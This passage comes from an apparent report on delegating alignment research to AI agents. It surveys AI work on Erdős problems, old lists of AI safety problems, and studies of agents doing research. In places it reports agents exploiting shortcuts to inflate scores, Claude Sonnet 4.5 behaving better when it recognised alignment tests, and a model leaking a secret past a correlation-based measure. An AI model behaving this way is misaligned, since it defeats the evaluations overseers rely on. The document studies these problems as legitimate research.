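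According to Sothanaphan, this was the first Erdős problem that people regarded as fully solved by AI alone. People still did plenty of work on the solution. Tao vouched that no human had supplied the mathematical idea, another reader searched the literature and found no earlier solution, and Sothanaphan worked with ChatGPT to turn the Lean proof into a proof a person could follow. Within days, Carl Pomerance obtained a similar result by extending his own earlier work. Barreto himself stresses that the AI's argument closely follows earlier human ones.

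The problem statement was corrected only after someone had solved the wrong version. The site's readers could have noticed the vagueness earlier, but they had little reason to resolve it until a proof depended on it. Having an agent make an attempt that uses little compute can therefore be a good way to find out whether a statement needs work, even if nobody cares about the answer.

A formal proof can also be correct when the written proof it is based on is not. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes a proof that ChatGPT drafted and Aristotle formalised in Lean. The mathematicians noticed a gap in the draft only after the formalisation. The proof needed a function that sent different inputs to different outputs, and the function in the draft did not. When they translated the Lean proof back into ordinary mathematics, they found that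 Aristotle had substituted a function that worked.

### Harder problems

Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems Aletheia solved had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. That explanation doesn't fit a result from May 2026. Erdős had asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only barely faster than $n$. An unreleased OpenAI model found arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ such pairs, for some fixed $\delta$ above zero. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), Will Sawin later showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014. Even this small fixed value contradicts the conjecture, which implied that any excess over 1 in the exponent would shrink to zero as $n$ grew.

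Quanta Magazine reports that the model used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem, and that related techniques solved other important problems within days. OpenAI sent the proof privately to independent mathematicians for checking, and they wrote a 19-page companion paper.

On 1 August OpenAI announced ten more results, this time with Lean proofs. The release named its twelve main formal statements, so mathematicians could read those instead of 249 pages to learn what the computer had checked. SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that mathematicians still need to read the statements. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* adds that OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged failures on other major problems, but that the company did not disclose how many.

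Tao made a similar criticism in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. According to the summary in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), he complained that companies announce successes but not failures, and often leave out how much computing they used, how much people guided the model, and how much of the solution was already in the literature. Nobody can work out a success rate without knowing about the failures.

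### Sixty-eight problems and a fixed budget

Adamczewski and Bloom designed their benchmark to address most of these complaints. In August 2026 Bloom chose problems from the 652 still open on his site, looking for ones that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. The chosen problems became 68 formal conjectures. A model gets one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and may prove either the conjecture or its negation.

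A program accepts the result only if it proves exactly the trusted statement from Lean's standard axioms alone. An agent therefore can't pass this check by redefining a term to make the conjecture trivial or by assuming the conclusion.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra's two solutions took $218 and $247. It also disproved a third conjecture in the same run, but at a cost of $405, which Adamczewski and Bloom did not count. (They had metered Astra at about half its eventual price and corrected the results afterwards.)

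The third was Erdős's problem 1, which dates from 1931. It concerns sets of $n$ whole numbers, none larger than $N$, in which every subset has a different sum. The powers of two up to $2^{n-1}$ are an example, with $N$ equal to half of $2^n$. Erdős asked whether $N$ must be at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. The best earlier construction had brought the fraction down to about 0.22, and Astra showed that it can be arbitrarily small.

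Adamczewski and Bloom then let Astra try again, with larger budgets and different settings. The table combines these attempts with the original run.

| Problem | Attempts that solved it | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 other conjectures | 0 of 172 | |

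All these attempts cost over $220,000 in computing, or about $44,000 for each conjecture solved, compared with about $10,000 in the official run. Most of the extra money went to problems that were never solved. But a single failure is weak evidence about a problem like 548. An agent with a one-in-three chance of success on each attempt will fail three times in a row about 30% of the time. A backlog should therefore record how many attempts an agent made and the spending limit for each.

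*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI's web page tracking the benchmark, reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, many of them in a single release from OpenAI.

### OpenAI's October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by another unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. That is about one family for every 11 problems, although a family is not the same as a solved problem.

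A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 others. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), a sign error had invalidated the main argument of one withdrawn manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but another account credits outside experts. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, and Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave that figure at the end of November. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the rest to be right or repairable, but thinks some contain errors, possibly serious ones.

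Few people can find those errors. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts related to number theory, his field. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the writing AI slop and said he would probably have deleted it if a stranger had sent it.

First Proof, a smaller project, gives a sense of how much labour a proper review would take. It tests AI systems on problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. In its second round, 30 expert referees judged 39 submissions, and seven of the ten problems received at least one passing answer. At the same ratio of referees to submissions, the 719 manuscripts that OpenAI has not withdrawn would need about 550 referees. The formal proofs would save them some work, but First Proof's referees also judged novelty, exposition and citations,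 which Lean does not check.

Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have released the formally verified manuscripts first. Sutherland also wants it to publish the problems its model failed to solve. An advisory group of mathematicians had asked AI companies to disclose the prompts they used, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI did not publish the prompts, and several mathematicians suspect the model came up with some of the questions itself.

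### Running a backlog that agents can exhaust

Statements in an alignment backlog will probably need correcting after agents start work, however carefully people write them. Of the 63 correct answers in the Gemini study, 50 solved a problem that nobody had meant to pose. The list's maintainer needs to be able to change a statement, save the old version, and record which version each answer addresses. Agents also need to know the conventions that a statement assumes. For example, a task on sycophancy should specify whether a model that hedges has given up its true answer.

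An entry should also record how hard people have tried to solve the problem. "Open" covers both questions that someone mentioned once and questions that dozens of papers have failed to settle. Neglected questions are worth giving to agents, since the answers may be useful and easy to find. But solving them would be little evidence of how agents will do on the others. Alignment is a young field, so many of its open questions may have had no attention.

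A team should request only as many answers as its reviewers have time to check. If reviewers can grade six answers a week, a batch of 200 will take them 33 weeks. At the Gemini study's rate, they would find 13 that address the intended problem. The team could ask agents to submit a short list of exact claims with each answer, as OpenAI did in August, and to attach whatever a program can verify. Reviewers could then start with the answers that passed the program's checks.

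### How alignment differs

In mathematics, a proof checker prevents nearly every kind of cheating, but it can't detect when a statement doesn't mean what people think it means. Alignment tasks have that problem too, and their scores usually also measure the property that matters on only a sample of cases. Unlike a proof about all sets of whole numbers, which covers every such set, a perfect score on 300 questions about sycophancy doesn't establish how the model will answer the next one.

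A faulty statement also often makes a mathematical problem suspiciously easy, which alerts mathematicians to the fault, though Problem 75 was an exception. A sudden rise in a safety score could come from a good method or a leak in the test, and someone has to investigate to find out which.

Negative answers are also easier to recognise in mathematics. Two of Astra's five solutions were disproofs, which count for as much as proofs. But an agent that fails to find a training method to cure sycophancy cannot show that none exists. Some mathematical benchmarks have the same weakness because they ask for a concrete object, such as a graph with certain properties, that may not exist. One of them estimates that 10% to 40% of its problems are unsolvable for this reason.

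A theorem is arguably only a proxy too. Bloom chose his 68 problems partly because he expected their solutions to contain important new ideas, but he warns that some may not, and says that mathematicians have yet to digest Astra's proofs. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter warning that the rush to solve problems could undermine the purpose of the subject. The obscure Erdős problems support this concern, since an agent can settle one correctly and teach mathematicians very little. Even then, the theorem is true and others can use it, whereas a misleading safety score could persuade a developer to release a dangerous model.

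The comparison with mathematics works best for the parts of alignment theory that are already conjectures, such as ARC's conjecture about reversible circuits. If someone can state these faithfully in Lean, a group that is short of reviewers could start its agents on them, because the proof checker would reject invalid proofs before anyone had to read them.

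## What became of earlier lists of AI safety problems

Most lists of AI safety problems were published as papers or forum posts, which nobody has to keep up to date, so it is hard to tell which of the problems have been solved. By contrast, Thomas Bloom corrects his database of Erdős problems when readers find mistakes in it.

Four of the main lists appeared between 2016 and 2024. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) presented five problems as ready for experiments. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Dan Hendrycks and three others, covered a wider range of problems for an academic audience, and two of its authors had also worked on the 2016 list. Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* followed in December 2022. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) covered both social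 and technical challenges.

| List | What an entry contains | Tests and baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | A problem, several possible approaches and suggested experiments | A baseline for scalable oversight only |
| *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* | A research area, the reasons to work on it and project ideas | No common test |
| Nanda | A question or small project, with a difficulty grade from A to D | None |
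| *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* | One of 18 challenges, with some of the list's 200 or more research questions | Questions without a test of success |

### The five problems of 2016

Amodei and colleagues were concerned with accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour by badly designed machine-learning systems. Their running example is an office-cleaning robot. It might knock over a vase to save time (a side effect), or close its eyes to avoid seeing any mess (reward hacking). People can't inspect all its work in detail (scalable oversight). While learning to mop, it might put a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration), and habits it learned in an office could be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

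*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike and others, 2017) introduced a benchmark for four of the five problems, leaving out scalable oversight. In its small simulated worlds, standard agents learned to earn the visible reward but failed where that reward left out something important. This was expected, since the agents had no way to notice what was missing.

A designer can penalise a robot for breaking a vase but can't list everything else it might damage. Amodei and colleagues therefore considered penalising side effects in general, which requires defining "change to the environment". A robot penalised for any difference from the room's starting state would try to stop people from moving things. Designers could instead compare the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing, but suddenly doing nothing is destructive if the robot is carrying a heavy box. Amodei and colleagues also considered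 limiting the robot's influence, measured by how precisely it can control what happens. By that measure, a button that cuts the power to a million houses gives the robot only one bit of influence, because it can either press the button or not.

Researchers tried several of these ideas. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes a gridworld in which the agent has to reach a location without irreversibly changing its surroundings. It also reports some success for inverse reward design, which treats the stated reward as incomplete. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) makes the agent consider tasks it might face later, and *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) is an attempt to go beyond toy environments. The work most easily traced to the list dates from 2017 to 2020.

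A general formula for side effects may matter less for language models, which are trained on enough text to guess that people don't want their vases broken. But people who write research tasks still face the original problem, because they can't list everything a solution should leave intact. Chen and colleagues' three capability tests, for example, can only detect damage to the capabilities they measure.

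The 2016 description of reward hacking needs the least revision. In one example, the robot's reward depends on how much bleach it uses, so it pours bleach down the drain. Amodei and colleagues suggested combining several rewards, as Chen and colleagues' overall score does with benchmarks, but warned that some bad behaviour might raise all the rewards together. That happened in April 2026, when the agents' shortcuts on maths and code raised their scores on both test sets. The experiments proposed in 2016 are more dated. They centred on "delusion boxes", which let an agent distort its own perceptions. Agents now find flaws in ordinary tasks without anyone adding such a box.

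In the experiment proposed for scalable oversight, an agent learns a simple task, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, but sees its reward in only a random 10% of episodes. The baseline is an agent that ignores the other episodes, and so needs about ten times as many to see the same number of rewards. A good method should learn nearly as fast as an agent that sees every reward. Performance gap recovered (PGR) also compares a method with both a baseline and a ceiling. One suggested method was to train a model to predict the missing rewards, much like the reward models used to train language models today. By 2017, OpenAI's Gym, a collection of practice environments, included a few oversight tasks of this kind, all using the pole and cart.

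The problem has changed, though. In 2016 the difficulty was that a careful judgement took too long, such as a few hours inspecting the office. With the systems that worry people in 2026, a judge may get the answer wrong however long they take. Solving the 2016 problem would not fix this, because an agent that learns perfectly from a tenth of the labels will also learn the mistakes in them.

Safe exploration was already the most studied of the five. Amodei and colleagues wanted a broad set of environments with different hidden dangers, and a single agent that could learn to avoid them all. By 2020 researchers had a separate benchmark for it, which *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* cites. For language models, much of the problem is now containment. An agent can practise on a closed computer system, which combines two of the 2016 suggestions, simulation and limits on where the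 agent can go. Its safety then depends on whether the system stays closed. The original problem remains for robots and cars. Researchers working on debate now also worry about too little exploration, in the form of exploration hacking.

For distributional shift, Amodei and colleagues ask for a system that usually does well on unfamiliar data and knows when it is doing badly. If $p_0(x)$ is how often an input occurs in training and $p^*(x)$ how often it occurs in use, one approach gives each training example the weight

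$$w(x) = \frac{p^*(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

Suppose noisy recordings make up 5% of a speech recogniser's training data and 50% of the recordings it processes in use. The method then gives each noisy training recording a weight of 10 and each clean one a weight of about 0.5. If only 0.1% of the training data were noisy, each noisy recording would have a weight of 500, and a few odd ones could dominate the result. The method also assumes that the right output for a given input stays the same, which nobody can test without labelled data from real use.

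In 2016 researchers feared that a model would not notice when its situation had changed. A model that does notice can also be a problem, because it may behave better when it recognises a test. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's alignment tests, largely because it recognised them as tests. When researchers partly suppressed this recognition, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The true rate is uncertain, since the suppression was incomplete and changing a model's activations can have other effects.

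### A critique from real failures

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares three of the five problems with real cases. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. US investigators attributed the crash to Uber's "inadequate safety culture", though it looks like a failure of safe exploration. Uber was testing an unfinished system on public roads, and its software did not identify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. But the operator had also been looking at a phone, and managers who could check on operators rarely did.

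Their example of a scalable oversight problem is IBM's Watson, on which a Texas cancer centre spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law barred the use of patient records, so Watson was trained on medical guidelines and journal articles. When a new cancer drug was approved based on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer, doctors revised their guidelines for lung cancer. Four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations.

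As an example of side effects, Raji and Dobbe cite a lawsuit over viewing records that Netflix released for a contest to improve its recommendations. The release stood to benefit the company but put its subscribers' privacy at risk. They conclude that safety research should pay more attention to everyday engineering mistakes, evidence from actual failures, and people other than the designer. Dobbe returns to this theme in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report.

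The Watson case partly supports the 2016 list, which includes this problem of using an easier substitute for the judgement that matters. The Uber case is harder to answer. Better software might have saved the woman's life, but so might a manager who checked on operators, and no benchmark for exploration would have revealed that nobody was checking. Where a task specification links the task to the larger concern, it can also state what else has to go right for a solution to prevent harm.

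### Counting what got done

Nobody seems to have counted how many problems from the 2016, 2021 or 2024 lists have been solved. Some topics from the 2021 list can be followed because Hendrycks co-wrote a 2022 sequel that recorded who was working on each. At that time, only a handful of people were working on making models averse to power. Power seeking and honesty now both have benchmarks, such as the text-adventure games in Chen and colleagues' study for power seeking and MASK for honesty. The sequel proposed work on honesty instead of truthfulness because training a model to be accurate also makes it more capable. It also expressed doubt that honesty would improve as models did, and MASK's results so far are consistent with that. The sequel listed "Nothing" as the current research on AI that does moral philosophy.

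Volunteers copied the problems on Nanda's list into a public tracker, the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*, with columns for existing work and for people currently working on each problem. In July 2023 only 12 problems had existing work, according to the prediction market *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023). Traders betting play money later estimated that 23% of the problems would be solved by 2025.

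In September 2025, about 15 of the spreadsheet's first 91 entries, or 16%, pointed to existing work. In March 2026, a second tracker, on the website Coda, had 339 entries and about a dozen visible notes, the latest dated April 2024. The count of notes may miss any that consisted only of a link.

These counts include problems that people have worked on but not fully solved. The market's title refers to the share of problems that will be "solved", but its rules count any problem with existing work, and some of the spreadsheet's notes claim only a partial solution. Many of the problems have no clear end. One is to see how far someone can get in reverse-engineering a neuron, and another is "What's up with few-shot learning?" The forum question *In your preferred area of AI alignment, what is the simplest concrete unsolved problem?* defines a problem as concrete if a neutral third party could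 consistently tell whether a proposed solution solves it. Someone replied by recommending Nanda's list, but much of it doesn't meet that definition.

People took up some kinds of problem more than others. At least four of the seven beginner problems about simple algorithms, such as sorting a list, had existing work listed in the spreadsheet, compared with none of the 23 about toy language models. The algorithm problems are more precise, since a researcher knows what the network is supposed to compute, but Nanda also rated them easier, so the spreadsheet can't show whether their precision or their ease attracted people.

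### Why the lists went out of date

Some problems were about a kind of system that researchers stopped studying. Amodei and colleagues wrote mainly about reinforcement learning agents, and noted that some of their problems made sense only for such agents. Nanda's list begins with language models of one to four layers. In 2024 Apollo Research published a new list of project ideas, explaining that Nanda's had been very useful to newcomers but no longer reflected the latest research. In the comments, someone who appears to be Nanda agreed that the old list was "SO out of date". The new list soon became dated too. Its first topic was the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, and in 2025 Nanda's team at DeepMind made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

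Other problems became part of ordinary engineering. Developers now routinely train reward models and confine agents to closed systems, so improvements in either may never be counted as progress on a list of safety problems. Amodei and colleagues expected some of this, writing that better learning from scarce rewards would be useful whether or not it made systems safer.

Authors also wrote lists to attract people to the field. According to the 2022 sequel, the 2021 paper avoided a full discussion of existential risk because many academics would not have been receptive. Nanda graded problems by difficulty and included several that invite readers to choose their own project. A problem can be worth listing because it teaches newcomers how to do research, even if nobody needs the answer. AI agents don't need the practice, so a team that copies such a list into a backlog should first remove the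 problems included only as practice.

Better upkeep would have made it easier to see what people had done, but it would not have kept the lists current. Apollo Research wanted different questions, which a complete record of answers to the old ones would not have supplied. The general statements of the 2016 problems lasted better than the experiments. "Agents exploit errors in their reward" still describes agents in 2026, while the pole-and-cart experiment has little to do with them. A backlog should therefore store each concern separately from its test, so that its owner can drop an outdated test without losing the concern.

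### Keeping a list current

Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) lists 13 core problems and counts the research agendas aimed at each. Twenty-nine agendas address goals that generalise badly to new situations, while none addresses the possibility that any plan good enough to solve alignment would be too complex for people to check. The list doesn't give each problem a status, so the counts show where people are working but not whether they are succeeding. A count of zero could mean that researchers have neglected a problem or that nobody knows how to start.

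A backlog needs an owner with time to maintain it. Spending 15 minutes on each of 339 entries would take about 85 hours. Agents could do much of the searching, as GPT-5 did when it found published solutions that Bloom had missed, but the owner should confirm that each paper answers the listed question, not just a related one. It also helps if the owner has a use for the backlog. UK AISI, for example, improved its problems when it had grants to award.

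Each entry also needs a status that means the same thing to everyone. One possible set is:

| Status | What the entry must show | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Open | A statement and a test | Anyone may claim it. |
| Claimed | Who is working on it, and since when | The claim lapses after a month without a result. |
| Attempted | The model, budget and number of attempts | The owner schedules another try when a better model appears. |
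| Passed | An answer that meets the criterion and passes a new held-out test | The owner checks how much of the concern remains. |
| Retired | The reason and the date | The entry stays readable and links to any replacement. |

Nanda asked people to date their claims on problems in his trackers, but nothing removed old claims, and some from 2023 were still there in 2026. A newcomer might avoid a problem because of a claim its owner has forgotten.

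A task's owner should not retire it only because models score well on it. If Anthropic had retired its alignment tests when the rate of bad behaviour reached zero, it would have done so just as Sonnet 4.5 learned to recognise them. The owner should first look for the same failure in another way, such as by using new scenarios or suppressing the model's awareness of being tested. If the failure reappears, the owner can retire the old test but should keep the problem open and write a new test.

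## How much of the research lies in stating the problem

Some alignment researchers believe stating an alignment problem well is most of the work of solving it. If they are right, people should spend nearly all their time writing backlog entries and let agents do the rest. Others think good problem statements come from trying to solve badly stated problems, so they see little point in perfecting an entry before anyone has worked on it.

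### The case for formulation

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, calls the aim of its research "deconfusion". In *2018 update our new research directions*, Soares (2018) describes this as becoming able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". For example, at ten he was confused about subtracting infinity from both sides of an equation, as were the best mathematicians of 1700, but by twenty he understood it because later mathematicians had worked out coherent concepts that he could simply learn.

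Soares thinks clear concepts matter more for aligning AI than for building it. Evolution produced human intelligence with no concepts guiding the process, and developers may reach very capable AI by similar trial and error. But aiming such a system at a goal requires knowing what "aiming" means, and Soares admits that he can't yet say. He writes that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle", a slightly weaker claim than that it is most of the work.

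John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, looks for the right framing of basic concepts. His essay *Why Agent Foundations?* introduces the view that substantial progress on alignment is unlikely until someone answers questions such as what it means for part of the world to optimise something. He uses the term "True Name" for a mathematical formulation that still holds when someone optimises hard against it.

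Suppose, for example, that a team wants a model's messages to reveal nothing about a secret number, equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1. If the team measures leaks by correlation, the model can send the square of the number. The correlation is zero, but anyone who reads the message learns whether the secret is 0. Mutual information measures how much one quantity tells you about another, and it is zero only when the message reveals nothing. Here it is 0.92 bits. An agent told to reduce the correlation could therefore succeed even though the model still leaks information. To solve the problem, the agent would have to bring the mutual information to zero.

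Wentworth also applies this concern to delegation in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (johnswentworth, 2023), which compares the person delegating to a client who hires an expert in a subject the client doesn't understand. The expert may hide flaws in the work, or both may wrongly believe they understand each other. Even a well-meaning expert may ignore a confused request and guess wrongly at what the client wants. Wentworth expects the client's ignorance to be the main bottleneck. However, people hire experts successfully all the time, which fits Leike's point that judging work is often easier than doing it. *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to* replies, in support of Wentworth, that judging might be only slightly easier. In 2021, for example, many people could not tell whether Yudkowsky or Christiano was right about how suddenly AI would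 advance, although both had argued at length.

Africa thinks a lack of precise questions holds up most of his team's agendas more than a shortage of people to run experiments does. One of his examples is a language model's "persona", meaning its stable pattern of behaviour. Before researchers can study personas rigorously, they have to decide whether a persona is a cluster in the model's internal activity, a hidden factor behind its answers, or something else.

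Africa's claim is about what limits the pace of research, which can change even if the importance of a good question does not. Suppose a project takes two weeks to formulate and eighteen to carry out. If agents cut the eighteen weeks to one and help people formulate the question twice as fast, each part takes a week, and formulation goes from a tenth of the total time to half. Africa therefore expects good direction-setting to become more valuable as research becomes easier to carry out.

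### The case for starting with a rough question

Soares's examples from the history of science can also be read as showing that experiments come before a formal statement. Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes on his electrical experiments, and James Clerk Maxwell later expressed them in three lines of mathematics. Soares uses this to show how much a formal statement helps other researchers, but Maxwell reached his statement by reading Faraday's work.

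In alignment too, researchers have discovered parts of a problem only by working on it. Nobody had listed obfuscated arguments as a problem for debate until Barnes had people debate physics questions. The flaws in the April study's success criterion appeared only when agents exploited them. In mathematics, readers of Bloom's site settled what problem 728 meant after an AI system had solved an easier version of it.

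MIRI's record also suggests that thinking about concepts first does not guarantee finding the right ones. Soares and Yudkowsky later concluded that their alignment research had failed, and they had no promising new direction. This could mean that the right formulation is very hard to find, which would fit Soares's view, or that they were looking for it in the wrong way. However, the research Soares announced in 2018 involved building software to test the researchers' intuitions, and he never proposed to rely on thought alone.

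### Research taste and diversity

Research taste is the ability to tell which questions and approaches are worth pursuing. Wen and colleagues suspect that trying many directions may work as well as having taste. Suppose an experienced researcher's chosen method works 30% of the time and a randomly chosen one works 5% of the time. Seven independent random attempts then have about a 30% chance of at least one success, the same as the researcher's single choice. This requires a way to score each attempt and variety among the attempts, since seven agents trying the same randomly chosen method still have only a 5% chance.

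The April study offers some support. Each agent in one team of nine received a different, loosely described direction, while the agents in another team received none. The team with assigned directions improved faster and finished with a higher score, but there was only one team of each kind, so part of the difference could be luck. Agents also succeeded with many approaches that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail, so the researchers' judgment of methods was not very reliable.

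The August study found less benefit from variety. Chen and colleagues sorted the agents' methods into families and found that variety stayed flat or fell slightly while scores rose. They also had a language model reject any proposal that was not novel enough. The resulting methods scored at least as well on the benchmarks. In the separate audit, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

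### Thirty human ideas

Chen and colleagues also tested whether agents do better when people choose their direction. They started 30 new runs, each with one of the 30 ideas from safety researchers. The agent had to implement the idea faithfully and then improve it, but could abandon it after a fair trial if something else was clearly better. Agents chose their own direction in 30 comparison runs on the same seven failures. The two groups reached similar scores. Giving a team of five agents five different human ideas did not help either.

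Chen and colleagues conclude that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. But they also say that the comparison does not test whether human ideas help, because all the agents first read a survey of published methods. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that built on a 2023 paper. In a single sycophancy run without the survey, the agents achieved 20.7% of the available improvement, down from 29.4% with it. Agents that were not given a researcher's idea were therefore still using older ideas from published research.

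People had also chosen the failures and the benchmarks before either group started. The result is some evidence that agents can choose methods for raising a fixed score about as well without a researcher's suggestion as with one, but it does not show that they could have chosen what to score. Wen and colleagues made a similar distinction in April, when they wrote that the main bottleneck was shifting from proposing and running ideas to designing evaluations.

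### Two questions from unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research questions that had no score to improve. They took one question from each of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and further credits for experiments. The unpublished papers' authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

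One question, from a paper Africa had co-written, was whether researchers can break a model's persona into traits and control those traits by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build an alarm for TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm should go off when the model becomes less accurate on new data, before anyone knows the right answers, and stay silent when the data have changed harmlessly.

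The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Africa reviewed the paper on personas and objected that the agent had hand-picked five traits, such as "cheerful" and "formal", without a good reason. The agent trained the model on text full of words typical of the traits, then measured the traits mainly by counting such words, so the measure was partly circular. The other agent tried a handful of signals from inside TabPFN, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "proof by example". The agent also proposed an alarm that ignored the model's internals, but Nguyen considered it a copy of earlier work. The alarm scored 0.60 on real changes in data and 0.76 on artificial ones, where guessing would score 0.5.

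The agents went wrong after forming their first hypotheses, which both reviewers said resembled their own early approaches. The agents tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and dropped them too soon. The agent studying personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers raised many of the objections human reviewers later made, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither agent started again, although both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

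Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same failures, though this agent did find a real dataset. Their evidence is still limited to two questions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and had already answered the questions in their own way. The agents also had to produce a paper even if they found nothing worth publishing, which may have encouraged weak negative results.

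Chen and colleagues' agents ran on the same model, Opus 4.8, and did well, as one would expect if a precise problem statement with a test makes most of the difference. But they also had a much lower standard to meet, since beating an untrained model is easier than writing a paper for a leading conference, and they could try again after every score.

Someone who thinks formulation is most of the work could also reply that the persona question was not yet well posed, because it left the traits and measures open. That seems fair, but if a problem counts as well posed only when the rest is easy, then formulation is most of the work by definition. A better standard is whether a third party could recognise a successful answer. The TabPFN question comes fairly close to meeting that standard, since anyone with the right answers can check whether an alarm went off when accuracy fell. The agents still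 made little progress on it.

### Three decisions

The dispute conflates three decisions: which concern to work on, how to make it precise, and which method to try. The table shows who made each decision in these studies.

| Study | Concern | Making it precise | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Researchers | Researchers | Agents, from loose directions | Much better than earlier methods |
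| Chen and colleagues, agents' own directions | Researchers | Researchers | Agents | Large gains on most failures |
| Chen and colleagues, human ideas | Researchers | Researchers | A researcher at first, then an agent | About the same |
| Kirgis and colleagues | The papers' authors | The authors in part; agents chose data and measures | Agents | Both papers rejected |

Agents chose methods well when someone else supplied the score. The evidence on whether they can make a concern precise is weaker and mostly unfavourable. When they had to choose their own traits, measures and datasets, they chose badly. None of the studies let an agent choose the concern itself, so whether agents could do that is untested in this work.

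### What a backlog can take over

If stating the problem is most of the work, a backlog can relieve people of choosing methods and running experiments, but someone still has to do the hard thinking before writing each entry. The number of good entries then depends on how many people can write them, and more agents will not help much. Soares described a milder version of this constraint in 2018, reporting that MIRI's earlier agenda needed a rare kind of mathematician, while its new directions were clear enough for good engineers to contribute.

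If problem statements improve through attempts, the owner can list rough problems and let agents work on them. People then have to read the failed attempts and decide whether the method or the problem statement caused the failure. Kirgis and colleagues' agents could not be trusted to decide this, since one of them took the failure of its ideas as proof that the problem had no solution.

If diversity can replace taste, people can also stop suggesting methods and spend the time on tests, but only for problems where a test can separate good answers from bad ones. Carlsmith hopes to extend the range of such problems. He would first use agents for experimental alignment research, including research on how to evaluate AI work, and then use the results to automate more conceptual research safely. Wentworth's objection would still apply if people asked for the wrong experiments.

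### An experiment that could separate the views

Kirgis and colleagues' method could help settle the dispute if agents received different versions of the same problem. In that study, the researchers wrote their questions after months of work, so the agents may have received better questions than the researchers had started with. A research group could instead save its question on the first day of a project and compare four versions of it when the project ends.

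| Version | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Early question | The question as the group wrote it before starting |
| Early question with trials | The same question, with instructions to run small experiments and rewrite it before the main run |
| Final question | The question as the finished paper states it, with the data, measures and test of success |
| Final question with method | The same, with the paper's main idea |

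If agents do much better with the final question than with the early one, the wording of the problem matters a great deal. If running trials on the early question closes most of that gap, agents can improve a problem statement by working on it, and a backlog can include rough ones. If the trials make little difference, people still have to supply the precise question. If agents succeed only when they are also given the method, stating the problem was not most of the research.

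With 20 projects, this would take 80 runs and cost up to $240,000 at $3,000 per run, not counting the computing for experiments. If the difference between two versions' scores typically varies by about 1.5 points from project to project, 20 projects would be enough to detect an average difference of roughly one point on the six-point scale. Reviewing could be harder to arrange than the runs, because each group would have to read four papers closely. The reviewers should not know which version an agent received, but they may recognise their own data and measures in a paper, so at least one other expert should also grade each paper.
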